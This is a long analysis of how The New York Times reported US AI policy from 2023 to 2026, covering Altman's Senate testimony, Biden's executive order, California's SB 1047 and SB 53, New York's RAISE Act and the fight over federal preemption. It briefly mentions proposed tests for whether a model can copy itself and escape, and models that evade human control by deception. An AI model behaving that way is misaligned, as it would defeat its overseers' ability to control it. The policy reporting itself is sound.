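# How The New York Times has reported US AI policy, 2023 to 2026

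## The Altman hearing and the Biden executive order, 2023

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, The New York Times has reported, mostly from Washington, on attempts by Congress, the White House and the states to write rules for artificial intelligence. Cecilia Kang covers technology and regulatory policy and previously spent ten years at The Washington Post, according to WPR's *Cecilia Kang*. Her biography at Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy lists her current subjects as the global AI race and technology companies' lobbying against regulation. David McCabe also covers technology policy. Reporters on other beats join them when a story involves their fields. David E. Sanger, who covers the White House and national security, wrote with Kang about President Biden's AI order in October 2023. Kevin Roose, then the paper's technology columnist, wrote about the order a day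 later.

Sanger and Kang's article was a news report and Roose's was a column. A reporter describes events and attributes opinions to the people who hold them, while a columnist may give his own. The Los Angeles Times' *Analysis on the news pages* says that news covers what happened, analysis explains why, and commentary addresses whether it was good or bad. American papers generally keep commentary on their opinion pages, but Roose's column ran in the technology section, so a reader could easily take it for reporting. News reports also contain some interpretation, because the reporter chooses the opening comparison and the words that set the scene. Both choices mattered in Kang's account of the best-known AI hearing of 2023.

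### The hearing of 16 May

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to Congress for the first time on 16 May 2023, before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI technology, also testified. Kang's report, which the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald republished, opens by recalling hearings at which lawmakers had dressed down Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Altman, by contrast, had a "friendly audience" and largely agreed with the senators that his industry needed rules. Kang called the appearance his "christening as the leading figure in AI" and noted that he had swapped his usual sweater and jeans for a blue suit. Both quoted descriptions were her own judgments, not attributed to a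 source.

The Times's reading of the hearing as friendly was right on the whole. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published a rush transcript the same day, and the senators' warmth is clear in it. Dick Durbin of Illinois could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new regime himself, and Altman said he loved his current job. Blumenthal said near the end that he sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness to take part. Other outlets described the hearing similarly. Axios headlined its report *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023), and VentureBeat's *In Senate testimony, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman agrees with calls* also contrasted Altman with Zuckerberg.

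Some senators pressed Altman harder. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked him to commit to not training models on musicians' copyrighted songs without their consent. He said that creators deserved control and should benefit, but he did not make the commitment. Jon Ossoff of Georgia warned him that the committee would look "very harshly" on technology that harmed children. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, doubted that an agency would work, since the companies it regulated would probably capture it, and asked why Congress should not simply let injured people sue. On WNYC Studios' *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, the journalist Will Oremus used the copyright exchange to criticize the coverage in general. He said that headlines presented Altman as inviting regulation, when there were kinds he was plainly not inviting. The criticism is fair, because "friendly" describes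 the senators' manner well but can hide how selective the agreement was.

The policy news in Kang's report was the proposal for a licensing agency. Echoing an idea of Marcus's, she wrote, Altman proposed an agency to license the development of large AI models, together with safety rules and tests that a model would have to pass before release. The transcript allows a finer division of credit:

- Altman raised licensing himself, in his opening statement, as something the government might require for models above a certain level of capability.
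- Marcus brought in the agency. He told Durbin that the country probably needed a cabinet-level organisation for AI, because the risks were so many and the work needed technical expertise and coordination.
- Lindsey Graham of South Carolina joined the two. Nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a regulator, he argued, and an AI agency should likewise be able to grant a licence and take it away. Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic.

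Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete rules only after this. Marcus asked for a safety review like the one new drugs go through, a monitoring agency with the power to recall products, and money for safety research. Altman spoke next and gave the plan that Kang summarised: a licensing agency, tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape, and independent audits. So "echoing" is a fair description of Altman's call for an agency, but less so of his call for licences. The credit matters because licensing looks less self-serving as the idea of an industry critic than as the idea of a company that would be among the first to hold a licence.

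The companies at the hearing did not agree either. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses, and told Graham she did not think a new agency was necessary. She softened her position later, when Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether she could at least imagine the need for one.

Kang quoted Altman's claim that the benefits of OpenAI's tools "vastly outweigh the risks", which came from his prepared remarks. Almost the same words appear in the written testimony in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). The other prominent quotation, "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", came from an awkward exchange. Blumenthal read aloud an old sentence of Altman's, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman then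 talked about jobs. Marcus objected that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had still not told the senators what was. Altman's reply included the sentence Kang quoted, but he spoke only of "significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. Readers cannot tell from the quotation whether he meant lost work, disinformation or human extinction, and the senators did not find out either.

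Kang also quoted a critic from outside the hearing, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre. The passage appears in the institute's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman urges AI regulation in Senate hearing*. West thought Altman's proposals did not go far enough, and she wanted limits on the use of AI in policing and on the use of biometric data, such as data about people's faces. She found it ironic that people who voiced concern about harms were rapidly releasing the systems responsible for them. She also observed that Altman showed no sign of slowing the development of ChatGPT. Altman told Hawley, however, that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but he rejected the six-month pause that Marcus and thousands of others had called for in an open letter.

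Altman's fame also drew public attention away from another AI hearing, which a different Senate committee was holding at the same time, three floors up in the same building. That hearing was about the government's use of AI. Stanford Law School, whose professor Daniel Ho was a witness at it, posted a summary calling it arguably the more important of the two.

### The lobbying article of June

Kang wrote about Altman again three weeks later. Her article of 7 June, The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023), covers much of the same conduct but describes it as a "lobbying blitz" that Altman had launched within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Citing lawmakers and the Biden administration, Kang reported that he had talked about AI with at least 100 members of Congress. He had also discussed it with Vice President Kamala Harris and members of the cabinet.

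Much of the article lists Altman's political meetings in chronological order. In January he spoke at an off-the-record breakfast for members of Congress. In March he met Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, at OpenAI's offices and told him that AI might cut the working week from five days to one. Early in May he went to the White House with the heads of Microsoft, Google and the AI company Anthropic. On the evening before the Senate hearing he had dinner at the Capitol with 60 House members and had ChatGPT draft a bill for them naming a post office after Lieu. After the hearing the next morning, he briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee, then had dinner with more than a dozen senators at a steakhouse.

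The testimony was one of many appointments in that calendar. In May, Kang had contrasted the senators' friendliness toward Altman with their treatment of Zuckerberg and Bezos. In June, she compared the executives' willingness to testify. Congress had needed to threaten subpoenas to get Zuckerberg, Bezos and Google's Sundar Pichai to appear, whereas Altman was eager. Her June account also explains the friendly reception on 16 May as the result of months of breakfasts, demonstrations and private meetings. Axios had mentioned the dinner on the day of the hearing, so it was already public. West made the same connection in an article excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI*, citing the "chummy" hearing as evidence of how well such private events work.

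The Times also changed whom it credited with the licensing idea. In May it described Altman as echoing Marcus. In June Kang presented the agency, the licences and the safety standards simply as Altman's proposals, and described who might gain from them. Some researchers and competitors thought OpenAI had too much influence over the debate. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, said that licensing and testing could favour established companies like OpenAI. "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder," she told the paper.

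Marcus had already raised this objection at the hearing, where he warned of regulatory capture, in which rules burden small companies so heavily that only large ones can comply. Altman had addressed the point in advance. He told Ossoff that the strictest rules should apply only above a threshold, to spare start-ups, academic researchers and open-source projects, and he told Peter Welch of Vermont that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. This answers only part of the objection, because a threshold would not protect a small company that wants to build a model as powerful as OpenAI's, the kind of competitor OpenAI would have most reason to fear.

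The June article is fairly gentle, despite its talk of a blitz and its use of the critical phrase "charm offensive." Most of the people Kang quoted had dealt with Altman and liked him, or worked with him: Blumenthal, Lieu, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, OpenAI's head of public policy, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some of the most telling detail came from Smith, who said that he and Altman read drafts of each other's memos and blog posts, and that the two companies had coordinated their message before the White House meeting. Schaake was doubtful, as was Hawley, who thought it too soon to be "too laudatory" of OpenAI.

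### The executive order of 30 October

Congress passed no licensing law that year. The White House instead issued an executive order, which is an instruction from the president to federal agencies and cannot give them powers that the law does not. Sanger and Kang (2023) wrote *Biden to Issue First Regulations on Artificial Intelligence Systems* before the administration had released the text, relying on what officials told them. They led with the requirement that companies test the most advanced AI products to make sure that nobody could use them to produce biological or nuclear weapons, and report the findings to the government. The order would only recommend watermarks on AI-made pictures, video and audio.

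Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, told Sanger and Kang that no government in the world had taken stronger action on AI safety. In a useful piece of conventional reporting, they printed the claim along with its limits. They noted that the United States had trailed the European Union in regulating AI, and that the order largely did not address existing chatbots, which people could already use to spread disinformation about wars or the coming election. They also reported that some of the order's directives were unenforceable, and that the president could not order the Federal Trade Commission, an independent consumer protection and antitrust agency, to write rules.

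Roose (2023), in *With Executive Order, White House Tries to Balance A.I.'s Potential and Peril*, instead asked who would be pleased with the order, and found something in it for almost everyone. Roose's earlier work had come up at the May hearing, when Marcus told Booker about his "famous article" on Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that had urged Roose to get a divorce. Marcus said that Microsoft's failure to withdraw Sydney had helped turn him towards policy.

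Roose began with safety advocates, who want rules against severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Some of them had signed a letter that year comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he expected them to welcome the order's reporting requirements. AI ethics researchers, whom he called the "A.I. ethics crowd", work mainly on present harms such as bias and discrimination. For them, the order included instructions to agencies on discrimination in housing, federal benefits and criminal justice. Companies got easier visas for skilled workers and no licensing requirement. Roose thought "gung-ho A.I. boosters", who want AI developed at full speed, might resent any limits.

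Roose's map is helpful to a newcomer, and the division between safety advocates and AI ethics researchers was real, but people's views did not divide as neatly as the map suggests. Roose defined the ethics camp by two beliefs, that near-term harms matter and that fears of extinction are overblown, but someone can easily hold the first without the second. Marcus, for example, spent most of his testimony on false medical advice, manipulation and invented news, then asked Congress to fund research on both short-term and long-term safety.

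Roose's evidence was uneven too, because the companies were the only group he had asked about the order. He had spoken to several executives that day and reported that they "seemed relieved", but he predicted everyone else's reactions. He wrote that safety advocates "will be happy", that certain provisions "will please" the ethics researchers, and that the boosters "may be upset". He quoted no one by name from any camp. A columnist may do this, and the predictions are plausible.

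Roose correctly wrote that the reporting duties would apply to models trained with more than 100 septillion operations, or single steps of arithmetic. That is 10^26, the threshold in the official text, Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order also sets a threshold for computing clusters, at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold is 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure, because of the fear of biological weapons.

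Altman had told Ossoff in May that a limit on computing power was the easiest kind to write, though perhaps not the best, since better algorithms would change how much a model could do with the same amount of computing. He preferred limits based on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone create new biological agents. The order uses both methods. It defines the models of concern by capabilities such as lowering the barrier to making weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control by deception. The 10^26 figure was a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce set better technical conditions. Roose expected the threshold to apply to the next generation of models from OpenAI, Google and others, consistent with Sanger and Kang's remark that the order was aimed at future systems.

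Both accounts stand up well against the text, with some slips:

- **Testing.** Section 4.2 obliges companies to report: on their training plans, on how they protect a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. It does not set a mark that a model must reach, or forbid the release of one that does badly. Sanger and Kang's wording, about tests to "assure" that nobody could make weapons with these products, promises more than that. Roose came closer when he wrote of sharing test results, but he put the duty "before releasing" a model, and the section says "on an ongoing basis", with no mention of release.
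- **Cloud services.** Both articles have cloud companies telling the government about their foreign customers. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to *propose* such a rule within 90 days, and the reports to the government would cover foreign customers who train large models with possible uses in cyberattacks.
- **Secrecy.** Roose wrote that companies would not have to disclose things they preferred to keep private, such as their training methods. That is true of disclosure to the public. Section 4.2 does demand information about "any ongoing or planned activities" in training, and the government could read that broadly.

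Both accounts were right about watermarking. The order required the Commerce Department to study the available tools and then write guidance, but it did not require companies to label anything. Sanger and Kang were also right about the limits of the president's authority. The order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators like the Federal Trade Commission, and elsewhere the text only encourages them to act. That is good accuracy for a report written before the text was public. The slips on testing and cloud services make the order sound somewhat stronger than it was, while Roose's line on secrecy makes it sound a little weaker.

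The executives' relief in Roose's column looks odd beside Kang's report from May. Then the chief executive of OpenAI had asked senators for a licensing agency, and an approving Graham had wanted it to have the power to put a company out of business. Five months later several AI executives were glad to have escaped a licence, which some in the industry had called draconian. Roose did not name them, so they may never have agreed with Altman in the first place, as IBM had not. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and by that May Altman himself was warning senators against rules that might slow American companies down, as reported by Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*

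## California's SB 1047 and the state bills that followed

While Congress passed no AI law, state legislators wrote their own. Kang reported in June 2024 that they had proposed about 400 AI laws in recent months. California was pushing hardest, and Colorado had already passed a law to protect consumers. The figure, which came from the technology trade association TechNet, suits an industry that complains of a patchwork of state rules, since it counts proposals, many of which never become law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official bill analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), lists TechNet among the opponents of SB 1047, the most ambitious Californian proposal.

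### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Biden's executive order used the same threshold for operations but only required companies to report on their testing, whereas SB 1047 would have made some releases unlawful.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, specify its tests and build in the ability to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and harm on that scale from a model acting by itself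 in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. A developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The state attorney general could have sued violators and, under the June version, recovered up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones.

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. On 15 August Wiener amended it heavily on the industry's advice, according to Bustamante. He dropped the threat of perjury charges and a proposed supervisory office, the Frontier Model Division. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that developers would instead send the attorney general a statement of compliance, and that yearly outside audits would begin in 2026 rather than 2028. The Columbia Journalism Review explained that the attorney general could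 still sue, but no longer over negligent safety practices before anything dangerous had happened. The Assembly approved the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then approved it by 30 to 9.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Wiener called the veto a "missed opportunity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

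### The article of August 2024

The New York Times had published *A California Bill to Regulate A.I. Causes Alarm in Silicon Valley* (2024) by 14 August, the day before the amendments. Kang wrote it with Cade Metz, who covers AI for the paper, and the NZ Herald republished it. Kang and Metz wrote that the technology industry was "in an about-face" and "recoiling" from the bill. Like "lobbying blitz" a year earlier, these phrases were the reporters' own judgment and were critical of the companies.

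The phrase is roughly fair to OpenAI. Altman had asked the Senate for licences and mandatory tests, and his company now opposed a bill that required tests but not licences. Metz and Kang reported OpenAI's answer that serious AI risks were matters of national security, which the federal government should regulate. Altman's request in 2023 had also been for a federal agency. The phrase fits "the tech industry" as a whole less well, because IBM had told the same hearing that it saw no need for a new agency. Wiener made a better version of the charge in the article, saying that the heads of Meta, Google and OpenAI had all volunteered to do the testing that the bill required.

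Counting from the "about-face" sentence to the end, and so leaving out the opening paragraphs, the article divides its people like this:

| | For the bill | Against it, at least as it then stood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quoted directly | Scott Wiener; Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety | Lauren Wagner, investor and researcher; Jeremy Howard, entrepreneur and researcher; Sebastian Thrun, entrepreneur and researcher |
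| Position reported without a quotation | | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic |
| Only named | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li |

The article includes three opposing voices and two supporting ones, or seven and two if the companies are counted. The supporters have more quoted words, roughly 115 to 80, mostly because Wiener speaks at length. Neither count makes the article lopsided, and the kind of supporter it quotes matters more. Wiener wrote the bill and Hendrycks's organisation helped him, so both had an obvious stake in it. Hinton and Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, had no such stake, but the article doesn't quote them. It gives them only two sentences, which name them as supporters and note that they had spent 18 months warning of the technology's dangers. The best-known scientists on the other side aren't quoted either, but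 Howard and Thrun make the technical case against the bill in vivid terms, and the article ends with Thrun.

He compared AI to a kitchen knife, which he said nobody should fit with an off switch. The Columbia Journalism Review repeated the comparison that month, along with Howard's "recipe for disaster", but used nothing from Hendrycks.

Metz and Kang were restrained about the companies' lobbying, writing that Google and Meta had sent Wiener letters "expressing concerns". Two days earlier, The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) had quoted blunter letters from the same two companies to lawmakers. Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". The Nation (2024) called the industry's reaction a "mask-off moment".

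Part of the article was out of date within a day. The "new state agency" that would define and monitor the tests was the Frontier Model Division, which Wiener removed from the bill on 15 August. The article lists Anthropic as an opponent of the bill "in its current form", but Wiener accepted several changes the company had proposed. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic then wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh the costs". Metz and Kang could not have known this, but anyone who relies on the article for the companies' final positions will get Anthropic's wrong.

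### Salons and effective altruism

Metz and Kang traced the bill to "AI salons" in San Francisco, where "young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers" discussed the future of the technology. Wiener attended several in 2023. He said he then created the bill with input from the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The reporters called the center a think tank with ties to effective altruism, which they described as a movement that had long been concerned with existential threats from AI.

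The bill's own supporters confirm much of this, including that the idea came out of a small social world in San Francisco that worried about AI. Scott Alexander, who sympathised with the bill, told their side on his blog Astral Codex Ten, relying mostly on anonymous sources. He quoted the passage about the salons without disputing it, and added that a former girlfriend of his had once explained AI risk to a state senator, who took it to heart.

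But the passage names only the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's three sponsors, the organisations that formally backed it and worked to get it passed. The other two were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action. Alexander described the latter's parent organisation as an ordinary progressive non-profit outside his own circle that wanted the benefits of AI shared widely. It contributed CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster for academics and others. The official analysis had listed all three sponsors in June, so the information was easy to find. Leaving out two of them makes the bill look like the project of one movement rather than of a coalition with different aims.

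The description of effective altruism is also narrow. It is a philanthropic movement that tries to choose causes by evidence and argument, and AI risk is one cause among several. A reader new to the term would think from this article that it was a campaign about AI. None of this is false, and the funding and friendships behind a bill are proper subjects for a reporter, but the coverage is unbalanced. Metz and Kang identified Hendrycks by his movement but his opponents by their jobs, introducing Li, for instance, as a former Google executive and Stanford professor. Alexander reprinted a passage from another report which adds that she had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill.

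### The comparison with search engines

As well as reporting opinions, Metz and Kang summarised research in one sentence, writing that studies "by OpenAI and others" over the past year had shown that current AI was "not significantly more dangerous than search engines". The sentence gives no titles, dates or figures. The claim is best treated as unverified until someone checks it against those studies and later studies of newer models.

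The wording calls for caution. "Dangerous" covers many things, and an experiment on whether a chatbot helps people plan a biological attack, for example, would not measure whether it helps with fraud or hacking. "Not significantly" is also ambiguous. In everyday English it means a difference is too small to matter, but in statistics it means the data could not distinguish the difference from chance, which can happen even with a large difference if the study is small. OpenAI, the only author named, was also lobbying against the bill.

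Even an accurate sentence about the safety of existing models would not have told readers much about SB 1047, because the bill was aimed at models that the Assembly committee described as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Evidence that the models of 2024 were safe is relevant to how urgent the bill was, but it does not settle whether the state should require tests of later models. Metz and Kang also cited a warning to Congress by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could soon help unskilled people carry out large biological attacks. But they wrote that studies "showed" that current AI was safe and that some experts "argue" that serious dangers lie ahead, which presented the first claim as a finding and the second as an opinion.

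### The open-source objection

The opponents' most substantial argument concerned open source, the practice of publishing software so that others can use and change it, which in AI usually means releasing a model's weights. Metz and Kang explained the argument well in several paragraphs. Start-ups that cannot afford to train a large model build on one that a large company has released. If the company fears being sued over what others do with its model, it may stop releasing models, which would hurt the start-ups even though the law does not apply to them.

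Wiener's usual defence, that the bill exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on training, does not meet this objection, because the exempt companies depend on those that spend more. The bill's text also partly supported the critics. Under the June version, a developer had to take reasonable safeguards against critical harm from its model's "derivatives", which included copies that other people had modified with up to 3 × 10^25 operations of further training. That is a good deal of retraining by people the original developer does not control. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, objected to this when they urged Newsom to veto the bill, writing that it was unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products".

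Other versions of the objection exaggerated what the bill would do. Metz and Kang relayed the critics' worry that companies would have to make "a legal promise" that their models were safe. The June text required "reasonable assurance" against an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe, which is a lower standard. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz argued that nobody could prove a program totally safe, as Government Technology reported, but the bill did not require such proof. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a hostile post on the blog From the New World, warned of fines that would bankrupt any individual or small company, but few of those could spend $100 million on training a model. The fear of a compulsory "kill switch" in open models was also mistaken, because the duty to shut down covered only copies that the developer controlled.

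Howard told the Times that if only the largest companies could afford to comply, they alone would control the most capable systems, perhaps one day including systems more intelligent than humans. Alexander thought it telling that OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed a bill that was supposedly designed to entrench them. Their opposition is evidence against a plot by the big companies, but it doesn't refute Howard's prediction about the bill's effects, because a law can entrench companies that didn't want it.

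Thrun preferred to regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself, a position close to what IBM had told the Senate. This approach works well when the user is a bank or a hospital that a regulator can inspect. Alexander replied that a terrorist group adapting a released model would not obey Californian regulations, so in that case the law can reach only the developer. The two sides disagreed less about open source in general than about how likely the terrorist case was.

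### Who influenced the veto

Investors feature prominently in the supporters' version of events. In July, Fortune (2024) had already described a fight between AI safety experts and some leading venture capitalists, which Wiener compared to the gang war in *West Side Story*. Wagner is the only investor in the part of the Times article counted above.

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that Newsom may have vetoed the bill to repay political favours. Ron Conway, a technology investor and one of Newsom's closest allies, had given $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall election and had apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Alexander thought Conway plausibly topped the list of people to whom the governor owed favours, and suspected something similar of the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. He dismissed Newsom's stated reason, arguing that nobody wanted the bill to cover small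 models.

The donation is worth reporting, but the rest is inference, and Alexander admitted that he did not fully understand why Conway opposed the bill. Newsom had said that summer that he wanted to keep California a leader in AI, and 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were based there, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. That aim could explain the veto more simply, without Newsom owing anyone a favour. Metz and Kang can't fairly be faulted for omitting the story about the donation, since they wrote more than six weeks before the veto.

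### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the bills of 2026

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of AI experts, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) noted that Wiener had tailored the bill to win the governor's support. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It relies on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have banned some releases. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, one year after the veto.

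The New York Times' *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) differs noticeably from the August 2024 article in its treatment of lobbying. It describes the technology industry's "war" against state regulation and the money committed to it. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had pledged $200 million to two super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The two people quoted are Wiener and David Grossman of the Consumer Technology Association, whom the paper identifies as speaking for a trade group. Grossman called the law a slippery slope.

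The version printed in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald does not mention the salons, effective altruism or any advocacy group. Newspapers often shorten syndicated articles, so these omissions do not prove that the Times had changed its view of the advocates. The Times did take a harder tone towards the companies, but much of that probably reflects events, such as the super PAC pledges of August 2025, which a reporter in 2024 could not have mentioned. The comparison also leaves out the Times's reports on the passage and veto of SB 1047, which might show a more gradual change.

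New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, another bill on the safety of frontier models, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing its text with wording from California's weaker law, and legislators negotiated some stricter measures back in, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The Times reported an unusual deal in which Hochul would sign the original bill and lawmakers would pass her changes the following year. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) relayed that report and attributed Hochul's proposals to industry lobbying. Hochul signed the bill in December, a week after President Trump issued an order meant to override state AI laws.

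The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both welcomed the act in comments to the Times, saying that it helped to have similar laws in two large states. OpenAI had changed its position again, having told the Times in August 2024 that states should leave serious AI risks to the federal government. But the two companies welcomed the act after Hochul had moved it towards California's version, so their approval is weak evidence that they now supported state regulation in general.

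The evidence on the 2026 bills comes from the Associated Press rather than the Times. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that legislators were turning from broad measures, such as holding developers accountable for bias, to narrower ones on children's use of chatbots or employers' use of AI. According to the version in Fortune (2026), they had introduced more bills than in 2025, and Republicans were among the sponsors. Some bills failed in Republican states. Florida's House refused to advance Governor Ron DeSantis's AI "Bill of Rights", and a Utah bill modelled on the New York and California laws stalled after the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo opposing it (Carrier Management, 2026). By October, Illinois had joined California and New York in enacting a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the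 Frontier* (2026).

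## The attempts to override state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

AI companies fought the state bills one at a time and also asked Washington for federal preemption, a national law or policy that overrides state laws on the same subject. Kang reported the request in The New York Times' *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules* in March 2025, two months before the House of Representatives voted on it.

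### The companies' change of position

Kang wrote that industry leaders had spent "just over two years" making the unusual request that lawmakers regulate them. She quoted Altman's 2023 testimony that AI could go "quite wrong" and that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent it. Since Trump's election, she wrote, the companies had "changed their tune, and in some cases reversed course". Meta, Google, OpenAI and others had asked the administration to block state AI laws and to declare it legal for them to train models on copyrighted material. They also wanted federal data, easier access to energy, tax breaks and grants.

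The companies did ask for looser rules. An AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *Trump's call for AI deregulation gets strong backing from Big Tech*, describes their lobbying and their argument that the United States would otherwise lose its lead over China.

Kang is less convincing about when the change began. She and Metz had already written of an "about-face" in August 2024, when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 and Biden was still president, so Trump's election cannot have started it. More probably, the election encouraged the companies to ask for more, since they went from resisting one bill in 2024 to wanting the federal government to block state AI laws in general in 2025. OpenAI had always preferred federal rules, but the requests Kang listed include nothing like the licence Altman wanted in 2023.

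Altman's next testimony to Congress, on 8 May 2025, mostly supports her. He told Senator Ted Cruz of Texas that staying ahead of China would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Goldman noticed that he had referred to AI safety dozens of times in 2023 and that the subject was now conspicuously absent. The hearing was about competition with China, which explains some of the difference, and he was still asking for some regulation. But this time he volunteered no plan for licences and said only that the country needed more chips, training data, energy and supercomputers.

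*How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump*, a February Times report by Kang and Metz, drew on interviews with more than a dozen people. Altman was a longtime donor to Democrats and had criticised Trump loudly during Trump's first term. Days before the inauguration, he spent 25 minutes on the phone with Trump and told him that the industry would achieve artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical point at which machines match human intelligence, before the new term ended. He and his partners also delayed announcing Stargate, a $100 billion data centre deal, so that Trump could take credit for it. Kang and Metz attributed Altman's success to a talent for "shape shifting". This history makes his change of tone in May less surprising.

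### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version pursued the same goal through funding conditions. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, states that kept their AI laws would lose access to $500 million in new federal broadband funding. A state that accepted some of the new money and then broke the terms risked its whole share of an existing $42.5 billion fund.

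The industry argued that 50 sets of rules would hold American companies back. "A fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down," Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with technology companies, told The Texas Tribune (2025). Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that has sponsored several state AI safety bills, replied that he would gladly see Congress pass a strong safety law and then preempt the states. But the moratorium offered no such law, and he thought it removed the only pressure that brought companies to negotiate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also objected in an opinion essay for the Times, calling a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology changing so fast.

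The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Perrigo and Chow (2025), in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*, presented the vote as a blow to the big technology companies. They also described the failure of a five-year compromise involving Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had pressed Altman about musicians' copyrights in 2023. The Associated Press attributed the defeat to a Republican split in *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban* (2025), which MPR News carried. The two accounts are compatible, but only the second explains the result. The budget bill needed only a simple majority, which Republicans held, so the companies lost because Republicans would not vote for the moratorium.

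### The investigation of David Sacks

The next attempt was in the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. On 20 November 2025 Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, were leading it. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that by 2 December Scalise was telling reporters the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption.

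Between those two dates the Times published *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). Kang and four colleagues alleged that Sacks was making policy for an industry in which he was still an investor. He could do both because he was a "special government employee", a status the White House usually gives to temporary expert advisers. He was not paid for his government work. In March he had received two ethics waivers, which stated that he had sold or was selling most of his AI and crypto assets and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work.

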